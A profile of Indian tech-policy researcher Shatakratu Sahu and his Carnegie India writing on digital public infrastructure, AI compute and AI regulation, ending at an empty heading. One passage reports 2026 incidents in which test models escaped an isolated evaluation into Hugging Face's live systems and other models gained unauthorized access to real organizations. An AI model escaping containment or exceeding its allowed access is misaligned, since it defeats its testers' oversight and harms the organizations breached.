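# Shatakratu Sahu: career and published work on AI governance in India

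## Career and first writing on technology policy

Shatakratu Sahu is an Indian lawyer who became a technology policy researcher. Until at least January 2025 he worked at Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. His most substantial publication is "India's Advance on AI Regulation", a November 2024 paper in which he and Amlan Mohanty set out what Indian officials, companies and civil society groups think about regulating artificial intelligence. In the preceding eighteen months he wrote about digital identity and payment systems, India's AI strategy, and who should have access to computing power funded by the Indian government. He wrote all of this with co-authors, usually Mohanty. The bylines do not show who contributed what, so the views described here belong to the co-authors jointly.

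### From the courts to Carnegie India

Sahu took a combined arts and law degree with honours at the West Bengal National University of Juridical Sciences in Kolkata. His Carnegie India staff biography, *Shatakratu Sahu*, lists two jobs before Carnegie, neither of them a research post. As an associate at the law firm J. Sagar Associates, he handled commercial and regulatory litigation before the Supreme Court, the Delhi High Court and various tribunals. He was also legal and policy adviser to KidsChaupal Infotech, an education technology startup. He has also written for newspapers, including the Hindu, the Telegraph and the Statesman.

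Carnegie India opened in 2016 and runs programs on political economy, security studies, and technology and society. Sahu worked in the technology program, which covers data governance, semiconductors, AI, shared digital systems, and India's technology partnerships with other governments. His job included work on the Global Technology Summit, a conference the centre has hosted with India's foreign ministry every year since 2016, as the Embassy of India in Lima noted in *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022).

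Sahu's earliest dated Carnegie publication is *Global Technology Summit 2022 Action Points* (Sharma, Rai and colleagues, 2023), a report on the summit's closed-door sessions published on 7 March 2023. He is one of seven authors, and the sections are unsigned. By December 2023 he was a research analyst and one of the summit's three conveners. He later became senior research analyst and senior program manager, and still held that title in *India's AI Regulation Journey* (Sahu, 2025), a video of 31 January 2025 about the November paper. Carnegie India now lists him as former staff but does not say when he left. Neither his starting date nor his present post appears to be public.

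Mohanty was a fellow in the same program, with expertise in privacy, content policy, platform regulation, competition and AI. The two write for readers who already know the Indian institutions, laws and programs they often mention. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on technology regulation, and the main statute is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). According to *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2025), Section 79 of the act gives online platforms conditional immunity for unlawful material they host, and without it they would risk secondary liability for a wide range of civil and criminal offences. The money for AI comes mostly through the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024. *A Tech Policy Planning Guide for India* (Bhandari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) puts the mission's budget at Rs 10,371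 crore, about $1.2 billion (a crore is ten million), for computing power, models, data, skills, startups and work on safe AI.

### Defining digital public infrastructure

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as identity and payment networks, on which public bodies and companies build services. The best-known examples are India's identity system Aadhaar, its payments network UPI, and CoWIN, the platform it used for Covid-19 vaccinations. In 2023 India held the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and wanted members to agree on a definition of DPI. The G20's Digital Economy Working Group hoped to have one by September.

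In *What is DPI?*, published on 17 May, Mohanty and Sahu (2023) argued that a clear definition of DPI matters mainly because it builds trust, which helps attract funding. They wrote that a clear definition of "digital public goods", a related category of open-source projects, had helped the identity platform MOSIP and others win institutional funding. They added that a definition helps businesses understand what they are joining, gives the public a standard for holding institutions accountable, and helps countries align their laws on matters such as cross-border data. Their figure of almost 13 trillion UPI transactions in 2022 cannot be right, because it would mean about 25 payments a day for each of India's 1.4 billion people.

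The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and others had already proposed definitions of digital public infrastructure (DPI). All of them described its purpose as providing critical social functions through tools such as identity systems, payment networks and data exchanges. They differed on whether DPI is a platform, a protocol, a system or just an approach to digitization, and on whether private firms could own and run it. Carnegie India proposed a revised definition at a small workshop for policymakers that it helped run alongside a G20 meeting in Kumarakom, Kerala. The participants then argued over each of the three words in the name.

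"Digital" was the least disputed word in "digital public infrastructure" (DPI). Everyone wanted governments to use digital tools for social development, though some worried about security, minorities, and people who would prefer to have a choice. "Public" was harder to agree on because it implies public benefit without settling who decides what benefits the public, who pays, or what companies may do. The dispute over "infrastructure" was about source code. Digital public goods are open-source by definition, but DPI does not have to be, so the choice between "infrastructure" and "goods" could decide whether outsiders may inspect the software.

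Minor terms also caused disagreement. To a government official, "interoperable" might mean systems that connect across borders and help trade, while a company might prefer it to mean compatibility within a closed network controlled by one firm or consortium. "Solution" has tied buyers to one vendor in past procurement contracts, and "system" was thought more flexible. These passages are the most useful in the essay because they explain how twenty governments could all like the idea and still fail to agree on the wording.

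Mohanty and Sahu therefore proposed that the G20 first agree on a short list of principles, such as openness, inclusivity, affordability and empowerment, and combine them into a definition later. They cited privacy law as a precedent, since countries with quite different ideas of privacy have come to share principles such as informed consent and data minimization, which they apply in their own ways. They expected governments to resist anything stricter, since each wanted room to pursue its own aims.

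At the time this was a sensible fallback. Chaudhuri (2023), in *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure*, recalled that in April officials and experts expected, at best, a light and loosely structured paragraph. Rudra Chaudhuri was then Carnegie India's director and an open enthusiast for DPI, but the German Marshall Fund's *The G20 Gathers* also records the agreement that followed. By June nineteen of the twenty negotiating teams were coming together, and on 19 August the G20's digital ministers, meeting in Bengaluru, adopted a description of DPI. It stands close to the Kumarakom wording:

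| Element | Carnegie India's workshop wording | G20 ministers, 19 August 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What DPI is | "digital solutions/technologies" | "a set of shared digital systems" |
| Connection | "interoperable" | "should be secure and interoperable" |
| Openness | "driven by open standards and specifications" | "can be built on open standards and specifications" |
| Access | to public or private services "at scale" | "equitable access", "at societal scale" |
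| Rules | "enabling rules" | "applicable legal frameworks and enabling rules" |
| Aims | innovation, inclusion, competition | the same, plus development and trust, with respect for human rights |

The ministers chose "systems", which the workshop had found more flexible than "solutions". They also softened the commitment to openness by saying that DPI "can" be open rather than that it is, and the accompanying framework allows both proprietary and open-source software. So people who feared that "infrastructure" would leave code closed to inspection had reason to worry. The description does not settle who pays for DPI or who judges its public benefit.

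The similar phrasing shows that the workshop was near the centre of the drafting, but not that Carnegie India should be credited with the text. Carnegie India's draft revised definitions already in circulation, and the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme were also advising the working group.

G20 ministers agreed on a description of DPI and a framework of principles on the same day, so they did not need the essay's proposal to put principles first. They reached agreement by making the framework "voluntary and suggested" and calling DPI an "evolving concept" that countries could adapt, the kind of latitude Mohanty and Sahu had said governments would insist on. In September the New Delhi Leaders' Declaration highlighted the framework, according to *India's geo-digital age is here*, an opinion article in ThePrint that Sahu wrote with Chaudhuri and Upasana Sharma, another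 Carnegie India analyst.

Sahu returned to DPI in May 2024, when he discussed its opportunities and difficulties on a podcast of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The episode is titled *Digital Transformation and Digital Public Infrastructure in India with Shatakratu Sahu*.

### A strategy for AI

The December 2023 opinion article is also the first of his dated works to treat AI as a policy question in its own right. Most of it celebrated India's technology diplomacy, and the authors described themselves as "more than optimistic", but they were less satisfied when it came to AI. India was about to host a summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 29 members, and they thought the country still needed at least the outline of a position on computing power and safeguards.

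That month's Global Technology Summit included a panel on the subject and a keynote on DPI and AI by Nandan Nilekani, the founding chairman of the authority that runs Aadhaar (Carnegie India, *2023 Global Technology Summit*, 2023). Mohanty and Sahu drew on the summit's discussions in *India's AI Strategy*, an essay dated 22 February 2024. They approved of the government's general approach of favouring innovation and using AI for welfare, including detecting diseases, raising farm yields and serving speakers of India's many languages. They also advised on the data, computing power and models this approach requires.

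They saw a shortage of structured material in Indian languages as the immediate data problem, because it leaves models biased and many Indians poorly represented. They wanted the government to make more digital content accessible and to share data with other countries, so that the large models others build on would reflect Indian culture. They also noted that the new personal data protection law excludes publicly available personal data, which may allow developers to train models on it. The essay presents this as helpful to innovation and does not discuss how the people whose data is used might view it.

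They advised that before spending heavily on computing power, or "compute", policymakers should first establish how much India already had and how much it would need. Without those numbers, they argued, policymakers could not sensibly decide, for example, which chips to subsidize. India faced expensive graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models), a shortage of skilled workers, and a market that a few suppliers dominate.

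The question about models was whether small open-source ones, each adapted to a particular task, would be enough for India, or whether it needed large proprietary ones, mostly foreign. Mohanty and Sahu reported a consensus at the summit that this was a "false binary" and that there would be room for both. Some technologists thought small models would suit India's planned uses, and others thought closed systems would be better for the military. In 2014 the government had adopted a policy of encouraging open-source software in its own offices. Mohanty and Sahu said that whether to extend this policy to AI was an important strategic decision, but they did not recommend either choice.

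At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, India's representative had said that innovation should not get ahead of regulation and had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. Yet Mohanty and Sahu, who were blunter about regulation, found no coherent strategy within India. They cited the government's response to deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that pass for real. It had issued "ad hoc advisories and legal threats", often after an incident involving a public figure, and the problem persisted. Mohanty and Sahu wanted technical guidance on how to apply the responsible AI principles that India had published in 2021. This guidance would set thresholds for transparency and accountability that are consistent across cases.

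The complaint is fair, but the proposed remedy is weak. Such guidance reaches developers and platforms that want to comply, and the essay does not explain how it would deal with an anonymous person who makes a deepfake to defraud or humiliate someone. Its other proposals go further: a classification of AI risks, an updated classification of firms in the AI supply chain, and liability rules, including "safe harbor" protection for AI systems. The liability rules matter because the immunity in Section 79 of the IT Act was written for firms that host other people's posts. A chatbot composes its own text, so it is not obvious that its maker should have the same immunity.

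Near the end of the essay, the authors write that India's light-touch approach would probably appeal to countries in the Global South, because these do not want "the developed world's obsession with 'existential risk'" to hold up their progress. Existential risk means the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or some comparable and permanent disaster. The authors attribute the impatience to developing countries, but "obsession" is their own word and they do not distance themselves from it. They cite no government that had expressed this view, and they do not discuss whether the risk is real. The remark is also in tension with their approving mention, a few paragraphs earlier, of India's signature at Bletchley. Their later paper, published in November, includes loss of control over AI among its five categories of risk.

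In June 2024 Sahu joined a roundtable on Indian technology. StratNews Global's *India’s Techscape Is Complex, Uneven* reports that he praised the country's focus on AI, asked for better worker training, and pointed out that India is rich in data but has to deal with an English-language internet. He also called for "a comprehensive regulatory framework". By November he and Mohanty were arguing that new AI regulations would be premature. The two positions are compatible if "framework" means a plan for who does what, but much less so if it means a new law. The report paraphrases him, so it is unclear which he meant.

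### Who should get the government's chips

In August 2024, MeitY invited companies to apply to supply AI computing services, with Rs 4,564 crore (about $544 million) set aside over five years for 10,000 or more GPUs. Academics, startups, researchers, small businesses and government agencies would be able to use them. Mohanty and Sahu wrote the chapter on this plan in the compendium that Bhandari and colleagues published on 13 November. They asked which of these users would get priority and for what purposes, which the ministry had left unclear.

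They proposed giving priority to national security, to strategic sectors such as space, telecoms, semiconductors and energy, and to scientific research in the public interest, for example in drug discovery or astrophysics. National security work would also need separate facilities and tighter access controls. They said that before allocating chips to anyone, the government should be able to argue that India would lose some strategic or competitive advantage if it refused. It should then assess how much computing each sector needs and publish fair criteria for choosing among applicants.

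The test is demanding, and it is in tension with the government's stated aim of "democratizing" access. A startup building a crop advice service in Odia would struggle to show that India loses a strategic advantage without it. Mohanty and Sahu would also let the government weigh social and environmental effects, but only as a further consideration. In the same compendium, Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary, listed agriculture, education, healthcare, water and sanitation as priorities alongside security uses, and suggested subsidies for startups that cannot pay the market rate. His list is closer to the welfare-based approach that Mohanty and Sahu had praised in February.

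The rest of the chapter is about avoiding waste. Chips age quickly, so the authors advised the government to buy or rent them in batches, from several suppliers, so that they don't go out of date before anyone uses them. The authors also compared buying with renting. Buying requires a large sum upfront, plus maintenance and staff costs. Renting avoids the upfront cost but leaves a private company in control of the machines, which matters if the government ever wants to shut down a sensitive system in an emergency. The budget comes to roughly Rs 4.6 million per GPU. At the market rate Kumar quotes, Rs 100 an hour, renting one GPU day and night for five years would cost about Rs 4.4 million. On those rough figures, the government could afford to rent all the GPUs it planned for, so the serious objection to renting is the loss of control.

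Nine months after the February essay, Mohanty and Sahu still could not say how India was using the computing capacity it already had. Some people doubted there would be enough demand for the new GPUs. Mohanty and Sahu asked for the Comptroller and Auditor General or an independent committee to immediately conduct a public audit of the National Supercomputing Mission, an existing government program, to show who was using its machines and for what. They wanted the monitoring to continue after that, partly to help decide whether the state should keep procuring computing power for others or leave it to the market, a question they did not try to answer.

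## What the 2024 interviews found and how the paper sorts AI risks

On 21 November 2024, Carnegie India published the pair's main paper on AI, *India's Advance on AI Regulation*. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) examined the state of AI regulation in India and what should happen next. They thought earlier writing on the subject was "disconnected, narrow, or superficial", and began by finding out who held which views.

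### Seventeen anonymous interviews

The authors relied on documents, press reports, several months of public and closed-door discussions, and seventeen interviews. They spoke to senior officials, industry executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars who work on AI policy in India. They withheld all their names because they were still involved in the issues.

Officials could criticize their own government because they spoke anonymously. One who helps frame AI policy said that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks of AI.

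But seventeen interviewees are too few to show how common an opinion is. The authors do not explain how they chose them or how many came from each group. An even split between government, industry and civil society would leave five or six in each, so "most representatives" may mean only a handful of people. The interviewees were also all specialists. Some civil society representatives wanted women, gig workers and other marginalized groups to have more say, since AI is likely to affect them most, but the authors did not set out to interview people from those groups. The paper is a good guide to the arguments among people close to Indian AI policy in 2024, but not to what Indians in general thought.

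### Where the groups stood

The government had changed direction more than once. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering an AI law. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned "regulation of high-risk AI systems". After almost a year of quiet, the ministry issued an advisory in March 2024 that took effect immediately. The advisory required companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models and to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes.

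The permission rule applied to "under-tested or unreliable" models, according to Mondaq's *A roundtable on AI legal hurdles and policy direction for Indian entrepreneurs*, an account of a meeting in Bengaluru that month. After sharp criticism, the ministry replaced the advisory within weeks. The new version exempted startups, among other changes.

Mohanty and Sahu attributed these swings to the lack of a single view within the government. MeitY preferred light-touch regulation, while a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention". One unnamed official suggested that the March advisory was another agency's work. That may be true, but it is only one person's account, and anyone at MeitY would have had a motive to blame somebody else.

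None of the industry representatives supported a standalone AI law. One warned that "urgency will create problematic regulation". Another said no new rules were needed because AI posed no new risks, but had little support from the rest. Some large companies had publicly asked for more regulation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said that no industry had ever fully succeeded in regulating itself, and the company wanted new laws for "highly capable AI foundation models", the general-purpose models on which others build products. Google wanted rules based on how people use AI. The authors' position was closer to Google's. They advised policymakers to regulate particular problems, such as deepfakes, and particular parts of the supply chain, such as training data, instead of the underlying technology.

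Civil society, which in the paper includes academics and lawyers as well as activists, was more suspicious. One scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that helps established companies. Another said voluntary pledges encourage experiments that could harm people. Yet most of this group opposed a comprehensive AI law for now. Some thought a single law would be too crude for so many different uses, and academics feared that new rules would cut off their access to AI systems for research on topics such as disaster management. They still wanted regulators to step in where AI could cause irreversible harm. One activist wanted immediate action on the government's own use of AI, including facial recognition in public services.

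The authors summarized the views of all three groups in separate lists of agreements and disagreements. Each agreement has a matching dispute:

| Broad agreement | Still in dispute |
| --- | --- |
| India does not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for now | Which binding rules it needs, and when |
| Existing regulations can deal with many AI risks | How far current laws can deal with them |
| Some risks may require new regulations | What the risks are, and whether they are new |
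| Government should encourage self-regulation at this stage, with extra rules for high-risk uses | Whether self-regulation is enough |

The agreement is weaker than it appears, since someone who believes existing law covers nine in ten AI risks and someone who believes it covers four in ten could both accept the second and third rows. The opposition to a comprehensive law is a more definite finding, but it was not unanimous. The authors reported that one group of lawyers wanted a separate AI law to deal with unintended harm from systems already in use.

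The text published with Sahu's video in January 2025 omits the qualifications and describes broad agreement that India "does not need a new AI-specific law". This claim is stronger than the interviews support, because a narrow law on automated hiring, for example, would be AI-specific without being comprehensive.

### From thirteen risks to five categories

Before sorting the risks, Mohanty and Sahu separated risk from harm, which is damage that has already happened. They defined risk as the probability of a future harm combined with its severity, a definition taken from a report by a group of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If probability and severity are simply multiplied, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts as much as ten certain deaths. A legal expert told Mohanty and Sahu that regulation should be based on risk, because harm "has already occurred"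 by the time regulators can respond to it. They agreed, and added that regulators should gather evidence of past harm to estimate future risk.

They then listed thirteen risks, each with an example of the harm it could cause:

- harmful content, privacy violations, cybersecurity threats and discrimination
- loss of control, national security, product safety and violations of intellectual property
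- market concentration, global inequality, job displacement, environmental degradation and superintelligence

The entries overlap. AI-powered cyberattacks, for instance, appear under both cybersecurity and national security.

The authors found no credible Indian classification of AI risks based on evidence of harm. A 2021 report from the government think tank NITI Aayog referred to risks without spelling them out, and a draft from the Telecom Engineering Centre dealt only with fairness. So they proposed five categories of their own as the most relevant to regulation. They did not show how they got from thirteen to five, so the last column of this table is a reconstruction:

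| Category | What it covers | Closest of the thirteen risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious uses | Misuse, including harmful AI-made content, that violates legal rights or threatens public order and safety | Harmful content, cybersecurity, national security |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Biased results, for example from unrepresentative data, that cost people money, opportunities or rights | Discrimination |
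| Transparency failures | Too little disclosure about how systems make decisions and what data trained them | Privacy, product safety, perhaps intellectual property |
| Systemic risks | Dependence on a few AI systems in critical sectors, and other market concentration | Market concentration |
| Loss of control | Too little human oversight of autonomous systems | Loss of control |

Four of the thirteen risks have no obvious place in the table. The authors would address job losses through retraining and unequal access to computing power through subsidies. They leave superintelligence for later and drop environmental degradation without explanation.

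They wanted researchers to study the five categories in detail and officials to check proposed uses of AI against them. A bank's credit-scoring model, for example, might raise questions of discrimination and transparency, and would also pose a systemic risk if most banks bought it. The classification was also meant to reflect Indian conditions, such as how widely people use AI and how well they understand it.

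Mohanty reused most of the scheme in a later solo paper on self-regulation, which also relied on anonymous interviews, this time with more than a dozen experts. That paper kept malicious use, discrimination, systemic risks and loss of control, left out transparency failures, and added threats to national security and public safety as a separate factor.

### Disasters without precedent

Classifying risks by evidence of harm suits problems that happen often. Police can count deepfake frauds, and researchers can test hiring software for bias. This approach is a much weaker guide to disasters that are rare or have never happened. If the chance of some AI catastrophe were the same every year, ten years without one would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an annual chance of about one in four. Regulators who wait for better evidence of harm may get it only from the disaster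 itself, which was the legal expert's objection to regulating by harm.

Mohanty and Sahu still had a good reason to ask for evidence. The March 2024 advisory was a recent example of hurried rulemaking, and imagined dangers could justify almost any restriction. One compromise would be to count near misses and test results as evidence, but they asked for "tangible evidence of harm" and did not say whether a dangerous laboratory result would qualify.

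The difficulty is clearest with superintelligence, which they described as AI that surpasses human intelligence and could threaten humanity's existence if its goals diverge from human interests. They included it among the thirteen risks but saw "no pressing need" to regulate it, because long-term risks may not call for immediate regulation. They did not estimate how far off it was or how long a government would need to prepare, so readers cannot tell whether waiting was safe. By the end of the paper, they cite superintelligence and job losses as examples of areas where India needs no additional regulation at all.

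Loss of control, by contrast, is one of the five priorities, though the authors meant something more ordinary than an AI acting against its makers' instructions. They cited a news story about an algorithm used by Spanish police that classified a woman as safe before her husband killed her. The danger there is that people rely too much on a flawed tool, and closer human oversight is a natural remedy.

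Events in 2026 did not fit neatly under either heading. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated evaluation and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. Mithun MK (2026) recounted both episodes in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion article in the Pioneer.

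The incidents support the authors' decision to make loss of control a priority, and they supply some of the evidence of harm the authors had asked for. They also make it harder to separate a present problem of poor oversight from a distant problem of machines with goals of their own, since the models at OpenAI got past limits the testers had set. None of the systems involved was a superintelligence, and the incidents do not show that one would destroy humanity.

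Some Indian writers concluded that the country could not leave extreme risks for later. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), of the Mumbai-based Strategic Foresight Group, argued in January, before the incidents, that existential risk "cannot be dismissed for India". India could do nothing about runaway AI once it existed, they wrote, so prevention was the only option. They wanted strict barriers to the entry of any model that posed even a distant risk of getting out of control. They also quoted a business leader who thought a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030 was reason enough to prepare. This reverses the 2024 paper's approach, on the reasoning that a small probability can justify action if the damage would be great enough.

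Ajay Kumar took a similar position on 1 October in his Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026). He proposed capability thresholds, with testing and oversight requirements that tighten as systems grow more powerful, much as laboratories face stricter rules for more dangerous pathogens. His argument bears directly on the 2024 paper's proposal to assess AI mainly by how people use it. A customer-service system, Kumar wrote, might start as a low-risk product and later become able to find and correct a company's errors on its own.

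Others still thought India had more urgent concerns. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said the country was not pushing the frontier of AI, so wider use and its consequences mattered more for now. At the summit India hosted in February, Abhishek Singh of IndiaAI said the country was not trying to "burn millions of GPUs" to build artificial general intelligence, according to BasisPoint Insight's *India’s AI Strategy Is Quietly Shifting From Ambition to Use*. Kumar himself conceded that development and productivity were India's more immediate needs. This is a sound argument about where to spend money but a weaker one about safety, because dangerous systems built in other countries could still harm India.

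MK took a position between the two camps. He wrote that governments should not base policy on one researcher's worst-case forecast, but should act when failures were already happening rather than wait for the worst case.

The government also acted, though mostly on nearer-term risks. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on regulating AI within a month, which would focus mainly on subjects including safety, deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Two weeks later he said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that required a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The ministry missed its deadline, and by 6 December it was citing developments in advanced AI models in connection with the delay, according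 to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

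## When to regulate: existing laws, voluntary rules and reserve powers

Mohanty and Sahu wanted the government to explain why India needed each new AI rule before writing it. They did not oppose regulation on principle, but they wanted it justified by a market failure, meaning harm or waste that a market produces when left alone. Officials had named several aims for AI regulation, such as reducing misinformation and balancing commercial interests, without explaining why any of them required a new rule. The IT minister, for example, had proposed a law that would affect contracts between creators and publishers, and Mohanty and Sahu could not see why the government should intervene there.

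### A test for new rules

They proposed a test with three possible answers:

- No additional regulation. This is the answer where nobody has evidence of consumer harm or another market failure, where existing law is adequate, where retraining or subsidies would deal with the problem, or where the matter is not pressing. Misleading advertisements for AI products are an example, because consumer law already covers them.
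- A clarification or targeted amendment. This is the answer where an advisory, a guideline or a small change to a statute would be enough, as the authors thought it would be for deepfakes.
- New regulation, to correct a market failure or protect consumers. They suggested considering a right to compensation for misuse of AI, a right to object to automated decisions, and transparency duties for certain systems.

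The test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule, which guards against hurried measures like the March 2024 advisory. It works less well for harms that victims cannot see. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, so she does not complain and the regulator never hears of a problem. One expert told the authors about a hospital that collected health data for a diagnosis and used it to train AI models without the patient's knowledge. In such cases, a transparency duty may have to come before evidence of harm, because nobody can collect the evidence without it. The authors wanted transparency duties but classed them as new regulation, which their test rules out until someone has evidence.

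Existing law also covers less than it appears to in the paper's table of applicable statutes. The authors listed four laws as applicable to discrimination by hiring software, which deal with disability, transgender people, wages, and crimes against Scheduled Castes and Tribes. Each protects particular groups, so an applicant whom the software rejected because of his religion or age would have to rely on something else. The authors named rights against algorithmic discrimination as a candidate for new regulation, but left the full survey of gaps to others. A legal expert had suggested that policymakers spend six to twelve months applying existing laws to uses of AI, with the law ministry's Department of Legal Affairs in charge.

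### A deepfake under existing law

Suppose a fraudster makes a video of a well-known company founder appearing to recommend a fake investment and posts it on a social network. The paper lists the provisions that apply when someone circulates a deepfake without the subject's permission. Several come from the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), the 2023 criminal code that replaced the Indian Penal Code.

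| Conduct | Provisions Mohanty and Sahu cite |
| --- | --- |
| Cheating by impersonation | Section 66D of the IT Act; Section 319 of the BNS |
| Transmitting obscene material | Sections 67A and 67B of the IT Act |
| Harming someone's reputation | Section 356 of the BNS |
| A platform's failure to take due care | Section 79 of the IT Act, with Rule 3 of the Intermediary Guidelines |

The fraudster's legal position is fairly clear, because cheating by impersonation is an offence with or without AI. The social network keeps its Section 79 immunity only if it meets its duties of care.

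It is unclear how the law applies to the company whose software made the video. Like the maker of a chatbot, it fits neither of the IT Act's main categories neatly. It does more than an intermediary, which carries other people's material, but unlike a publisher it does not decide to release the video. One lawyer told the authors that people were stretching the definitions "too thin". One company may also have trained the model, while another built an app on it and a third runs the servers. The authors therefore chose the middle answer of their test. India could keep its existing offences, but regulators should clarify which companies the rules cover and when those companies are liable.

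The few Indian court decisions on modern AI give this view some support. Most involved AI-generated likenesses of public figures, and judges seemed content to apply existing laws. But famous people can afford lawyers and can usually get a platform's attention. These cases therefore don't show that the law works as well for a student whose classmates circulate a fake nude image of her.

### Voluntary, shared or binding rules

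Where new rules might be justified, the authors compared three ways of making them. Under self-regulation, companies agree on rules among themselves. Under co-regulation, the government helps develop the standards or endorses them. Binding regulation gives the rules legal force, as the European Union's AI Act does. Drawing on a report from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, the authors considered self-regulation flexible and informed by industry expertise but weak on accountability. Co-regulation lets companies and regulators revise rules together but often lacks enforcement. Binding regulation provides enforcement but risks delay and rigid rules written by people who do not know the technology.

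Supporters of self-regulation pointed out that NITI Aayog and the Indian Council of Medical Research had already proposed it for AI, and that it had worked in Indian digital advertising. They also thought that companies had commercial reasons to keep voluntary commitments, such as winning procurement contracts, and that these commitments could coexist with stricter rules.

Sceptics of self-regulation included people in industry and government as well as activists. One expert objected that those "who stand to profit" from AI cannot be the ones to decide its social effects. Executives said a recent attempt at industry guidelines for generative AI had failed because the text was too broad and too prescriptive. Another executive thought the government did not trust big technology companies enough for self-regulation to work. Some officials thought certain risks required binding rules.

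Another objection was that self-regulation does little to distinguish good companies from bad ones. Voluntary frameworks were defended as "low-effort promises" that help startups signal seriousness to the market. But a careless company can make a low-effort promise as easily as a careful one, so customers learn almost nothing from it.

Mohanty and Sahu defended self-regulation as a starting point rather than answering these objections one by one. They argued that it would be cheap to administer, let regulators learn from companies, and establish basic norms before anything compulsory. They wanted companies to begin with commitments on safety testing, misinformation, privacy and security, and industry bodies to write codes for different sectors and kinds of company. Treating self-regulation as a first step is a fair reply to the complaint that voluntary rules are weak, since stronger ones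 could follow, but it does not answer the objection about who decides. If companies write the first norms, officials will probably start from them when they draft binding rules.

The authors' position on co-regulation is harder to defend. Many of the experts they consulted said India needed it urgently, because it would relieve public institutions and hold companies to account better than self-regulation does. These experts also thought it might be the best way to handle high-risk uses, but the authors advised against it until it had worked in other fields. Indian "self-regulatory bodies" often operate under strict government oversight, which makes the term confusing. Past schemes had suffered from conflicts of interest, poor governance, a lack of independent funding, and officials' reluctance to give up authority. The government had also rejected several proposals from the online gaming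 industry, leaving the industry without rules.

These are real defects, but conflicts of interest and poor governance can damage a purely private scheme as badly, and no official has a role in correcting them there. The authors' condition may also be impossible to meet, because co-regulation cannot be shown to work in any field if the government keeps rejecting proposals. In the meantime, high-risk uses would depend on existing law and voluntary codes. Their own plan also comes close to co-regulation, since they wanted MeitY to set baseline requirements across sectors and support voluntary codes.

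### Cost and state capacity

The authors had no estimate of what an AI law would cost Indian businesses, so for comparison they used the European Commission's estimate that complying with the AI Act would cost between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion. They acknowledged that this was a small part of the EU economy, and it comes to between 0.01 and 0.02 percent of the GDP figure they gave, $16.6 trillion. The Indian government expected AI to add nearly $500 billion to the country's GDP by 2025. Compliance costs of the European size would hardly threaten a gain that large, so the figures are weak support for the argument that India should wait.

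The better argument is about burdens that are hard to measure. Executives described "psychological costs", citing the Apprentices Act of 1961, which gives officials wide discretion to impose fines. A startup founder said that requirements such as appointing a local data protection officer frighten entrepreneurs. Unclear or premature rules could also increase litigation. The paper fairly adds that delay does harm too, including the loss of rights and freedoms, and that some people credit the IT Act with helping India's e-commerce industry grow.

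Interviewees also doubted that the state could carry out new AI rules. They described five gaps:

- too little technical expertise
- no clear and timely guidance from regulators
- a lack of investigative powers
- ineffective or inconsistent enforcement
- a lack of ways for people to get complaints resolved

This is a good reason not to pass an elaborate statute that nobody can enforce. But the existing laws, which the authors were relying on to handle most AI risks, also need investigators and working complaint procedures. The gaps also affect their test, because a state that cannot investigate will find little evidence of harm and so, under the test, will have little reason to regulate.

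To improve enforcement, they proposed either giving MeitY more resources to act as both policymaker and regulator or creating a new regulator for the IT Act and AI. They expected either option to help separate policymaking from enforcement, though only the new regulator would do so.

On these grounds they recommended self-regulation for "at least" the next six to twelve months. They concluded that binding rules would be expensive, that co-regulation was "broken", and that self-regulation was relatively efficient. They gave no separate reason for choosing this period, which is the same as the one the legal expert had suggested for studying existing law.

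### Seven steps and a reserve power

The paper ends with a plan for the government:

1. Study what AI can do and how each sector uses it, partly through market studies.
2. Classify the risks by evidence of harm, starting from the paper's five categories.
3. Look for gaps in existing law, using the three-way test.
4. Encourage self-regulation.
5. Create legal powers to deal with market failures quickly.
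6. Leave most rules to sector regulators, with MeitY setting baseline requirements, the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat coordinating, and a national AI safety institute supplying expertise.
7. Consult a wider range of experts on issues such as bias, privacy, security and copyright.

The fifth step is the most ambitious. The government would be able to specify which kinds of company in the AI supply chain particular rules cover. If it had evidence of market failure, it could also create new rights for citizens or impose obligations such as testing or audits on any class of companies. Ministers cannot give themselves these powers, so Parliament would have to pass a new statute or amend the IT Act. The plan to hold off on AI legislation therefore requires some legislation, but a short enabling act would be enough, which is consistent with the authors' opposition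 to a comprehensive law. Parliament would have to pass it before an emergency began, because the government would not act swiftly if it still had to ask for the powers.

The authors also left the limits of these powers vague. They did not say who would judge whether there was evidence of a market failure, how long an order could last, or whether Parliament could overturn one. An expiry date on each order and a duty to publish the evidence would have made the proposal safer.

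### The case for a law in the same month

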